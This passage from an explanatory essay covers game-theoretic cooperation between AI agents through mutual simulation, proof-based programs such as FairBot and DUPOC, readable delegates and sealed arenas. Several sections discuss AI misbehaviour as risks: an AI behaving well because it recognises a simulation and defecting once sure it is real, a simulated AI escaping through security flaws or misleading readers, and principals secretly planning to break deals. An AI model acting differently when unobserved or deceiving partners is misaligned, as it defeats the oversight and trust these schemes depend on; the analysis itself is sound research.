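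Because of its link to repeated games, simulation also has their problems. One agent can demand that the other let itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten, and punish any refusal. Kovarik and his co-authors expect agents to agree to the device only if each hopes to gain from it, which would rule out the worst results but not every unfair one. A fixed limit on the number of simulations is a more practical worry. If both agents know that the device can run at most four, an agent that has watched four knows it is real and defects. An agent that has watched three then has nothing to gain by cooperating, since agents at any level above it will defect anyway. The same reasoning applies to agents that have watched fewer, so nobody cooperates. To avoid this, the agents must not know in advance where the chain of simulations has to end.

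### When one side pays to simulate the other

If only one agent can simulate, there is no regress, but simulation may cost money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI invest it. An honest AI earns a $50,000 profit, which she and the company split, while a dishonest one takes the whole $150,000. If Alice can't check whether the AI is honest, she keeps her money in the bank.

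Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn exactly what it will do. She still can't count on it always being honest, because if it were, she would save the fee and trust it blindly, and the company would then be tempted to cheat. In the cooperative equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and trusts it blindly otherwise. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000, whereas neither gained anything without simulation.

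A lower fee makes the company cheat less often. If the fee were $1,000, the company would cheat only 1% of the time. Surprisingly, a lower fee doesn't make Alice simulate more often, because how often she simulates depends on what the company stands to gain by cheating, which the fee doesn't affect.

Kovařík and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that when the only obstacle to cooperation is one player's lack of trust in the other, letting the first simulate the second creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided the simulation takes few enough resources. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. For example, two partners could start a business that earns each of them 100, but one would keep its share in an account with a four-letter password. Guessing the password is too risky for the other partner, because a wrong guess means jail. But if that partner can simulate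 the account holder choosing a password, it can steal the money. The account holder expects this and refuses to start the business. Hotz's reluctance to give his source code to a negotiating partner is reasonable in cases like this. A joint simulation would be safer if neither side received the other's code and the screen showed only the moves.

### Whether the copy is the agent that acts

Everything so far assumes that the copy matches the real AI. Kovařík and his co-authors acknowledge that the other party might hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

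The best way to prevent an agent from acting differently from its copy is to let the copy itself act. In a program game, no separate agent behind the submitted program can do something else. Kovarik and his co-authors describe a practical version in their work on joint simulation. Alice and Bob are each willing to give generously to a charity if the other does. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and each gives her a program that takes in the results of the nested simulations and returns an amount. Cecile runs the simulations and donates the amounts that the top-level programs return. If Bob gives her a misleading program, its output still determines how much of his money she donates.

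This moves the problem to Cecile, whom both must trust and who must actually control the money. Two superintelligent AIs may have no such neutral party. Kovarik and his co-authors suggest that cryptography might let the players run the simulation jointly, so that nobody learns anything if one of them deviates. If the AIs keep acting from their own machines, each needs evidence of what the other's machine is running, which attestation is meant to provide.

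### Copies that know they are copies

An AI might also behave well in the simulation because it recognises it as one, as current models often seem to do with tests. In joint simulation, this is harmless, because a simulated agent that knows what it is wants the real opponent to cooperate and so has every reason to cooperate itself. The danger is that a real agent realises it is real. With the payoffs used here, an agent that thinks it is real with probability *r* expects 3*r* from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so it will defect if it is more than two-thirds sure. The simulation therefore has to be realistic, and the real deal has to look as though it could be a simulation.

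Kovarik and his co-authors see no obstacle to this in principle, because an AI perceives the world through a stream of bits and a simulation can supply the same bits. In practice, they expect the difficulty to rise sharply with the agent's contact with the outside world. Cecile's task is easy because the programs receive only a list of numbers. If they had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, she would also need convincing replicas of the banks.

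One proposal is to look for an agent advanced enough for the task but simple enough to simulate without its noticing. This seems realistic for a swap of access keys, because the agent needs to know almost nothing about the outside world. It is much less realistic for an AI that has to negotiate over months with live information.

### The cost and danger of running another mind

Fully simulating a large AI takes as much computation as running it, and nested simulations multiply that computation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long run times as a weakness of the FairBot. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan on the AXRP podcast, Oesterheld agreed that with a small ε, the programs waste a lot of effort simulating each other back and forth. He suggested that a program could first analyse both programs, recognise that the chain of simulations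 will only pass cooperation upwards, and skip the simulations. That works for two short, readable FairBots but probably not for two neural networks, because the analysis requires the kind of reading that simulation was supposed to replace.

Opaque agents could choose a larger ε, but they would lose more to defectors. They could also share the computation needed for a joint simulation. Neither would help an AI that lacks the compute to run its much larger partner even once.

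Running a stronger AI could be dangerous as well as computationally demanding. The copy might find a security flaw in the machine it runs on, or produce messages that mislead whoever reads them. The obvious precaution is to run it on an isolated machine and let out only its move. In a prisoner's dilemma the move is a single bit, which leaves little room for persuasion. But the machine still has to be secure, and Kovarik and his co-authors are confident about Cecile's arrangement only if it is.

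### Chance and changed circumstances

A faithful copy can still act differently from the original if both make random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when simulation reveals only the probability of each action. In its example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot is honest, she and Bob make $20,000 each; otherwise, it steals the loan. She can pay $2,000 to learn how likely it is to be honest.

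Bob does better with a robot that is honest 99% of the time than with one that is always honest, because Alice would still lend to it after checking. The same reasoning leads him to keep lowering the robot's honesty until it reaches 83.3%, where Alice gains nothing on average by lending. She can then never recover her fee for simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulating she doesn't lend. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't make both players better off in any game where the simulated player responds to the simulator's move.

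Partial trust can make the deal work. Suppose Alice can also make a safer loan, which earns each of them $10,000 if the robot is honest and limits the theft to $25,000 if it isn't. Suppose also that the robot can't tell the two loans apart. If the robot is honest less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers the safer loan, which is worse for Bob. At 88%, the full loan earns her nearly $6,000 on average, enough to cover the fee.

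Running the copy more than once can help too. In a game from Cooper and her co-authors, one player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the other. Money sent doubles to $6, and the receiver either returns $4 (fair) or keeps everything (greedy). Suppose the sender simulates the receiver once and sends the money only if the simulated receiver is fair. A receiver that is greedy with probability *g* then earns (1 − *g*)(2 + 4*g*) on average. When *g* is small, this is more than the $2 it gets by always being fair, and it reaches $2.25 when *g* is 1/4. If the sender runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the receiver earns (1 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*) on average, which is never more than $2, so its best policy is to always be fair.

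Removing the private randomness would be simpler still. A party that wants the deal can submit a program that makes no random choices, or one that takes its random numbers from a source both sides share.

The circumstances may also change between the simulation and the deal. The original may have learned something new, or the offer may be worded differently, and an owner with a hidden trigger could choose the wording to its advantage. The parties can prevent this by agreeing to fix the exact program and input beforehand. That works for a swap of keys but not for a promise to behave well for ten years, because nobody can write down ten years of inputs in advance.

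### Prediction without understanding

Even a perfect simulation shows only that the opponent cooperated on this occasion, not whether it would have cooperated regardless of what the other program did. A FairBot that meets a program that always cooperates will cooperate too and get 2, although it could have had 3 by defecting. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that one would like to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if one defected.

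An AI could run its opponent against a program that always defects, but that only shows how the opponent treats that program. It could also run the opponent and return "defect" whenever the opponent tries to simulate it. This comes closer to showing how the opponent would treat the AI itself, but it requires control over how the programs call each other, and each additional test requires more simulations.

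Oesterheld is also unsure whether it is wise to exploit a program that always cooperates if its author understands the game. The author might have picked it at random from a set that also includes a second program, which cooperates only with those who cooperate with the first. An AI that seems to be facing the first program may therefore be in a simulation that the second is running to test it.

For the exchange of computing time, the lack of an explanation hardly matters, because the derivation does not depend on why the FairBot's opponent cooperates. Hotz's claim that trust requires readable internals is therefore too strong, at least for a deal that the parties can reduce to a fixed program and a fixed input. But a run is weak evidence of how an AI would act in cases that nobody has run. One AI may cooperate because it values the partnership, and another because it is not yet strong enough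 to win a fight. Both make the same move in the simulation, and the difference appears only when the balance of power changes.

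## Cooperation by proof about the other side's program

A mathematical proof about a program can cover cases that nobody has run. Research on programs that prove things about each other grew out of a simpler idea that requires neither running nor understanding a program.

### A program that cooperates with its own copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered program games in which the players' programs run on a shared computer. *P*(*Q*) is the action that program *P* picks when it reads program *Q*. If the players submit *P* and *Q*, they play *P*(*Q*) and *Q*(*P*) and get the payoffs of the original game. The pair is a *program equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

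Tennenholtz started from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can compare with other files. This comparison is enough for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both AIs in the computing-time example submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both cooperate and get 2. An AI that submits any other program gets at most 0, because the texts differ and its opponent defects. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot and trace it to work by Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s.

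The same trick supports many other deals. The players can agree on a program that contains a part for each of them. The program plays its owner's part if the texts match, and otherwise does whatever hurts the other player most. Tennenholtz used this to prove a folk theorem like the one for simulating programs, for payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently and perhaps at random. In the computing-time example, the lowest payoff that one AI can force on the other is 0. So one AI could always cooperate while the other cooperates only half the time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. The first AI would still do worse by submitting a different program, because it would then get at most 0.

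Any harmless rewrite of CliqueBot, such as adding a comment or translating it from Python into C++, breaks the cooperation. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

Critics of CliqueBot tend to overlook that it can compare two files without understanding either AI, which is an advantage for opaque agents. Two AIs that can talk beforehand could agree to use the same file. CliqueBot's fragility matters when they write their programs separately, or when each wants its own program to do other things as well.

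### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A sturdier program would look at what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Oesterheld's simulating FairBot does this by running the opponent. He named it after an older program, the FairBot of Barasz and colleagues, which searches for a proof instead. The older FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are text, and any text can be encoded as a number, so statements about programs can be written as statements about numbers.

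FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only if it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates, and the opponent will in fact cooperate as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and both should defect. Vladimir Slepnev first proved the result in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

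The notation □*X* means "Peano arithmetic has a proof of *X*". By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves □*X* → *X* ("if *X* has a proof, then *X* is true"), it also proves *X*. For example, if it proved □*X* → *X* where *X* is 2 + 2 = 5, it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The theorem is surprising because □*X* → *X* seems like something one should be able to assert about any statement.

Let *A* be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and *B* the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

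1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 does, so □*B* → *A*. Likewise, □*A* → *B*. Peano arithmetic can prove both statements from the programs' code.
2. So if *A* and *B* both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*.
4. So if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*".

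Each FairBot's search therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

All the surprise is in Löb's theorem, whose proof is short. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □*X* → *X*.

1. Logicians know how to write a sentence Ψ (psi) that refers to itself and amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then *X*". So Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → *X*.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. That is a proof of □Ψ → *X*. By checking it line by line, one also gets a proof of □Ψ. Put the two together, and *X* has a proof. So □Ψ → □*X*.
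3. By assumption □*X* → *X*, so □Ψ → *X*.
4. That is exactly what Ψ states, so Ψ now has a proof.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true and provable, and *X* follows by step 3.

No infinite regress arises, because Ψ refers to itself in a single step. The two FairBots also don't need to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems, provided the systems share a common core strong enough for the argument.

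The core is enough for cooperation but does not prevent exploitation. In one of their examples, a FairBot that uses Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction still cooperates with an ordinary FairBot. But an opponent could exploit the false axiom by submitting a program that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction. That program always defects, yet this FairBot would "prove" that it cooperates and so cooperate with it.

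### PrudentBot and the stronger proof system

FairBot has the same drawback as the version that simulates its opponent. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 2, when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't do this, because almost anything can be described as an unconditional cooperator. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, which nobody feels obliged to repay by infecting friends.

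To tell a FairBot that will provably cooperate from an opponent that always cooperates, a program has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Checking only how the opponent will treat the program itself gives the same result in both cases. Barasz and colleagues prove that, among programs that decide by proofs of this kind, any program that provably cooperates with FairBot on the basis of that check alone also cooperates with the unconditional cooperator.

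Their PrudentBot cooperates if it finds both a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3.

FairBot should pass, since it does defect against a constant defector. But it does so because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and it is hard to prove that a search has failed. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the constant defector defects. To conclude that it has no proof of the opposite, it would have to rule out that it contains a contradiction, and Kurt Gödel showed that it can't prove this about itself. (This follows from Löb's theorem, with a contradiction as *X*.)

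PrudentBot therefore runs its second test in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. That system proves that FairBot defects against the constant defector. Ordinary Peano arithmetic can't prove that FairBot defects, but it can prove that the stronger system has such a proof. This settles the second test, and Löb's theorem applies as before, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots. If it ran both tests in ordinary Peano arithmetic, it would not cooperate with itself.

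The payoffs from the computing-time example show the differences. Each cell gives what the program on the left earns:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot | Rewritten copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot looks best here, but no program does best against every opponent. For any program, someone can write another that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

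### Searches with a limit

FairBot and PrudentBot are idealisations, since no computer can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that the argument for cooperation still holds for programs that stop their search at a finite limit.

His version of FairBot searches only proofs of up to *k* symbols and cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Otherwise it defects. He and his co-authors later named this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". When *k* is tiny, it defects against every opponent because no proof is short enough.

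Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "DUPOC with limit *k* cooperates with a copy of itself". Critch's theorem applies when the proof system can show, for every *k*, that *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* symbols. The system then proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. DUPOC meets the condition because it cooperates whenever it finds a proof of *p*(*k*) with at most *k* symbols. So two DUPOCs cooperate once *k* is large enough.

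The proof fits within the limit because one general proof covers all large values of *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* only requires writing in that number, which takes about as many symbols as *k* has digits. If *k* is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, this adds roughly a hundred symbols to the proof, while the limit is *k* symbols.

The two programs don't have to be copies of each other or use the same limit on proof length. Critch proved that they will cooperate if each one always cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will. His proof assumes that both limits are large and that each program allows longer proofs about longer opponents. Unlike CliqueBot, such a program can cooperate with one that its author has never seen.

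Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two of these programs would do. All of them either got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. He later gave about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty five minutes to discuss the question, and around 95% expected defection.

### Institutions that cooperate or defect by prophecy

Critch and colleagues treat these programs as designs for institutions, and compare DUPOC with its mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which seems kinder. CUPOD defects only after proving that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits anyone. One would expect two CUPODs to cooperate at least as well as two DUPOCs.

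But with a large *k*, two CUPODs defect against each other. The proof is the same as for DUPOC, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". If there were a short proof that they defect, they would find it and defect, so the prediction of defection is self-fulfilling. With a small *k*, such as 10, no proof fits and CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects. If *k* is a billion (about 200,000 pages), CUPOD finds the proof that this program defects, and defects too.

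Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions should adopt DUPOC-like policies, under which they cooperate once they know the other side will, before becoming more transparent to each other. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they become transparent without first changing their policies, they could end up defecting against each other, as the two CUPODs do.

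Critch and colleagues also sketch a "cooperative affidavit" for two organisations that have made this change. Representatives of each inspect the other's policies, culture and staff. Both then sign a document predicting that they will cooperate, on the grounds that each can read the records and has a policy of cooperating when it knows the other will. The document is circular and has no means of enforcement, but if the policies are real, it is enough to lead both organisations to cooperate. That condition is hard for a human organisation to meet, because its directors can change their minds after signing, but easier for a program that runs exactly as written.

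Many AI systems choose their words partly at random, so nobody could prove that they always cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a DUPOC that doesn't need such a proof. It cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. When two of them meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% if *q* is 95%.

The other result is less encouraging for opaque agents, because DUPOC cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify. It defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to check, even if that opponent would have cooperated every time. This gives everyone a reason to submit readable programs, which Critch and colleagues count as an advantage. They leave open whether a population that contains DUPOCs would evolve towards programs that are easy to check.

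### Machine-checked results

In 2022, Critch and his co-authors listed ten open problems, some about a single match between two programs a few lines long. Duclaux and colleagues settled several of them in 2026 and checked the whole theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The work has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Because Lean checks each proof, readers don't have to trust the agents, though they do have to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

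About 96,000 of those lines establish the step of Löb's argument that turns a proof of Ψ into a proof that Ψ has a proof. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the new proof is at most a fixed multiple of the original's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much looser limit for their system, under which the new proof's length can grow as fast as the sixteenth power of the original's. This limit is enough because the argument uses the step only on proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

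They also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, but an argument from this symmetry could fail because the proof system might encode the two words differently, leading to proofs of different lengths.

Duclaux and colleagues built a system in which this can't happen. It has one symbol for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always make opposite moves against each other. Since DUPOC is unexploitable, it defects and CUPOD cooperates. With the payoffs of the computing-time example, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD loses 1, whatever the value of *k*.

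Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They set its match against an unconditional cooperator as an "easy" exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues showed that this answer was wrong by proving that, with a large enough *k*, the program defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that the program defects can be extended by a line or two into a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The program would find that proof and defect. Since a proof that it defects would therefore make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that it does defect. If specialists can misjudge a program this short, an AI shouldn't rely on an informal reading of a program it is about to accept.

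### Why a failed search is hard to certify

Some matches are still undecided, all for the same reason. Suppose a program searches for a proof of up to *k* symbols that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates; if not, it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate, making the proof's conclusion false. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof of *k* symbols or fewer can show this. Any proof that the program defects must show that the search failed, which takes more than *k* symbols.

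Nobody knows how much more it takes in general. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open question in logic about how many symbols a proof system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of *n* symbols or fewer reaches a contradiction. Of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs they studied, 69 have a definite outcome and nine depend on questions of this kind.

One of the twelve programs searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and cooperates if the search fails, so it cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. DUPOC may be unable to prove within its own limit that this program will cooperate with it, in which case DUPOC defects against a partner that was going to cooperate. A DUPOC with a vastly larger limit than its opponent's could check the failed search exhaustively, but one with an equal limit could not.

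PrudentBot is affected most. Its second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. When the opponent is a FairBot or another PrudentBot, this means proving that the opponent's own proof search fails. If proof length were unlimited, PrudentBot could use a stronger proof system for this test. Under a length limit, a short enough proof may not exist, and then PrudentBot defects against DUPOC and even against itself. Someone who wants to cooperate with programs of this sort would do well to submit one that cooperates because it has found a proof rather than because its search failed.

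DUPOC does well even though these questions remain open. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the equilibria among eight programs that can read each other fully. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. In simulations where successful programs spread, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. Adding two programs that each defect specifically against one of the provers reduced this to 97.5%. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so cooperation is not guaranteed.

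### Hotz's objection

In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Hotz wrote that a player in the prisoner's dilemma aims to convince the opponent to cooperate while defecting. DUPOC answers that part of his case well. Nobody can persuade it to cooperate with a program that will defect, because it cooperates only if it has a valid proof that the other program will cooperate, and no valid proof of a false statement exists.

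His broader objection is that this works for special programs and not for programs in general. He is right, and DUPOC defects when it finds no proof. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of cooperative programs that take longer and longer to verify that the other side will cooperate. They show that any program of the type they study that defects against a constant defector will fail to cooperate with the slower members of this family. Still, the programs that do cooperate include many more than exact copies, and the players decide which programs to submit.

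The objection is much stronger when the program is the neural network itself. The proof that two FairBots cooperate starts from a fact visible in their code, that each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, and then applies Löb's theorem. To use the theorem for two networks, someone would first have to prove the same thing about how each responds to evidence about the other, and nobody knows how to do this for a large network.

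The case of one network facing one DUPOC is easier. If the network makes no random choices and cooperates when given DUPOC's code, then a full record of its computation is a proof that it cooperates. A DUPOC with a high enough limit would find this proof and cooperate too. The network only has to analyze a program a few lines long. But the record would include billions of arithmetic steps for every word the network reads or writes, so running the network would take far less computation. The record would also show only how the network responds to that one input.

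Critch and colleagues are more optimistic about extending the theorems. They argue that an agent doesn't need to use formal logic, as long as it can represent numbers and computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. They expect highly general AI to have these abilities. But the proof also needs a guarantee that the AI will act on its conclusions, which these abilities don't provide.

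The programs don't have to search for long, because DUPOC accepts a proof from any source. Going through every possible text in alphabetical order takes exponentially long, which is why Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs would do instead of running them. But Critch and colleagues note that if the proof of mutual cooperation is the first text both programs check, they finish in a fraction of a second. Two AIs seeking a deal could therefore prepare the proof together and submit it with their programs.

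### What the theorems assume

Barasz, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and answered "no, not yet". They considered the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their setup.

The theorems assume that each AI runs the program it shows the other. If an AI sends a copy of DUPOC but runs something else, its partner will find a valid proof about the wrong program. The logic can't help with this, because a proof about a program's text can't show which program a distant machine is running. A commenter on *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate* called this problem the real crux of the dispute and suspected that it has no practical solution.

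Both sides also need a common formal language. Their proof systems can differ, but the systems must share enough axioms for Löb's argument to work, be able to describe what each program does, and prove only true statements about that behavior. For short programs, the two sides can meet these requirements by agreeing on standards.

The limit on proof length has to be high enough, but the theorems establish only that some sufficient limit exists. For several matches, including DUPOC against a program that always cooperates, Duclaux and colleagues show that a short enough proof must exist but do not produce it, so their method gives no figure for *k*. Two AIs that rely on DUPOC would want to have the actual proof before they submit anything.

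The last assumption is that the program's output is the action. Critch considers two of his programs running on separate computers in separate rooms. Once one of them has found its proof, it can't take advantage of the other by printing "defect", even though the other computer couldn't react in time. Its code determines what it prints, and the other program has already used that code to prove what it will print. But this proof doesn't bind the AI that submitted the program if that AI still holds the keys to its computing time.

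## Opaque AIs that act through readable delegates

DUPOC and similar programs are a few lines long, while the AIs Hotz had in mind are networks with billions of weights. Vladimir Nesov, commenting online on the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate, argued that this difference matters much less than Hotz thought. The mathematics of program equilibrium doesn't require the programs to be the players themselves, so an AI that nobody can read can send a readable program to negotiate for it. People could do the same, and Nesov thinks this would work better for them than negotiating contracts in person.

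In the computing-time example, each AI can use any process, however obscure, to decide whether the swap is worth making. If it wants the swap, it writes a short delegate such as DUPOC and gives the delegate the access keys. The other side can then check a few lines of code instead of predicting how the network behind them would negotiate.

Sending a readable delegate is in the principal's interest. Suppose its delegate would cooperate with any delegate that cooperates in return, and the other side's delegate manages to confirm this with probability *r*. If the other delegate confirms it, both delegates cooperate and both principals get 2. If not, the other delegate defects, the first delegate predicts this and defects too, and both principals get 0. The principal's expected payoff is therefore 2*r*, and any needless complexity that lowers *r* lowers that payoff. A principal that hopes to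 cheat might prefer a delegate too complex to check, but the other side can treat an unreadable delegate as a refusal to deal.

A readable delegate is well suited to swapping keys because it needs to know almost nothing about what its principal wants. Dividing up a thousand different resources is harder. The principal could privately work out what each package is worth to it and give the delegate a table of those values, which anyone could read even though nobody could follow the reasoning behind them. But no table covers every surprise in a ten-year deal. A delegate clever enough to handle surprises would probably have to be a neural network, so the other side would again be dealing with an agent it cannot read.

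### An arena that reveals only the verdict

Hotz didn't want to give his source code to someone he was negotiating with. Nesov's answer is an *arena*, a sealed environment that takes in the delegates, lets them examine each other and reveals only the result. Neither principal sees the other's delegate, so a table of prices stays private. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested a similar sealed environment, but theirs would hold copies of the AIs themselves instead of just their delegates.

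Even a bare verdict reveals information. If the arena reports no deal at a price of 5, the seller learns that the buyer's limit is lower, and a seller who can keep making new offers will soon find that limit. The parties would have to cap the number of attempts.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the delegates to prove that they will cooperate. Two AIs that can see each other's programs can prepare the proof together beforehand, but in a sealed arena the delegates have to find it themselves. They could get help from a powerful AI inside the arena without trusting its reasoning, since DUPOC accepts a proof from any source as long as every step is valid. Only the short program that checks the steps has to be readable.

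Nesov compares delegates to formal company bylaws, and Duclaux and colleagues list bylaws and national constitutions alongside software and model weights as devices players can use to commit themselves. The comparison works well for readability, since a supplier can find out who may sign for a company, and up to what sum, without knowing what the directors privately hope to get from the deal. But the supplier relies on the signature largely because a court will hold the company to it, even if the whole board later regrets it. Without a court, the bylaws only describe how the company intends to behave.

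### A delegate that doesn't know the plan

Another participant in the discussion made much the same point about AIs. In the scenario that worried Yudkowsky, superintelligent AIs are dividing up the world and no neutral party can punish a cheat. Each AI's obvious move is to send a delegate that doesn't know its principal's real aims, let the delegate win the largest concessions it can, and then break the deal itself.

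Large demands are a minor problem because the other delegate can read them and refuse. A more serious problem is that a delegate may not know its principal's plans. If the principal secretly intends to betray the agreement, the delegate can still be honest, and inspecting its code won't reveal the plan. The plan does no harm if the arena holds the only working keys, but if the principals have kept copies and can ignore the verdict, they face the original dilemma again.

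Nesov concedes that the main difficulty is for both sides to know that both will respect the verdict, whatever it turns out to be. He agrees that if they can't expect this, there is no point in discussing the details of the negotiation, but he claims that once they can, it no longer matters that the principals are opaque, secretive or willing to lie about themselves.

He is also fairly hopeful that the condition can be met. He argues that others can investigate whether a principal will follow a verdict, as they can any other fact, and that lying about it leads to a wasteful conflict that both sides would like to negotiate away. This last step is weak because each side would do better still as the only liar, and a second negotiation to prevent lying needs a respected verdict just as much as the first.

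Delegates therefore reduce the problem of trust without solving it. An AI no longer has to predict how an unreadable network will act in a complicated deal. It only has to find out whether that network can go back on the result, and it may be able to do this by examining the locks and keys that enforce the result rather than the network itself.

### The tournaments of 2013 and 2014

The argument also depends on delegates being able to read each other in practice, and an early public test of this went badly. In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong entered programs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each program received the other's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that ran its opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperated only if the opponent cooperated with that program. According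 to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner, which favoured defection, scored 39 points.

Luck strongly affected this ranking. Three entries that cooperated with everyone scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times, all three averaged about 26, and the winner fell to third place behind two programs that did use their opponents' code.

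Those two rarely cooperated, though. One cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that opponents that tried to simulate it would run out of time and lose a point. The other was written to copy the moves of programs that simulated their opponents. Its author expected many such programs, but it met few, and it never cooperated with anyone in the original tournament. The entry that came last searched its opponent's code for particular words. One commenter worked out that it would cooperate with a program that always defects, because that program didn't contain words such as "eval" and "thread".

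Most contestants had little experience with the programming language, and several said they had run out of time. The results probably reflect inexperience and lack of time more than what programs can learn from each other's code.

The organiser of a second tournament made it easier for programs to read each other by letting them simulate their opponents before every move. Eleven programs played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. *Followup to: Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* reports that in 963 of 1,000 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. All three simulated their opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection. They cooperated if it would and defected otherwise.

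Being easy to read seems to have helped. DavidMonRoBot, which tied for first place, kept its simulations short so that other programs could simulate it without running out of time. Pip had nearly 500 dense lines of code and sorted its opponents into elaborate types. The organiser couldn't fully work out what it did, and it never got past the first stage. But in a game of 100 rounds, programs can also base their choices on each other's past moves. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that tit for tat, which reads no code, would have done about as well.

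### Language models that read and write delegates

An AI would presumably write its own delegate programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs. The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public software library. The models had to predict from the code alone whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

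The strategies' names hint at how they behave, so the researchers replaced them with meaningless ones and removed all comments. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It still scored 84.2% when they also scrambled every other name in the code, so it was evidently following the programs' logic and not just their labels. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices.

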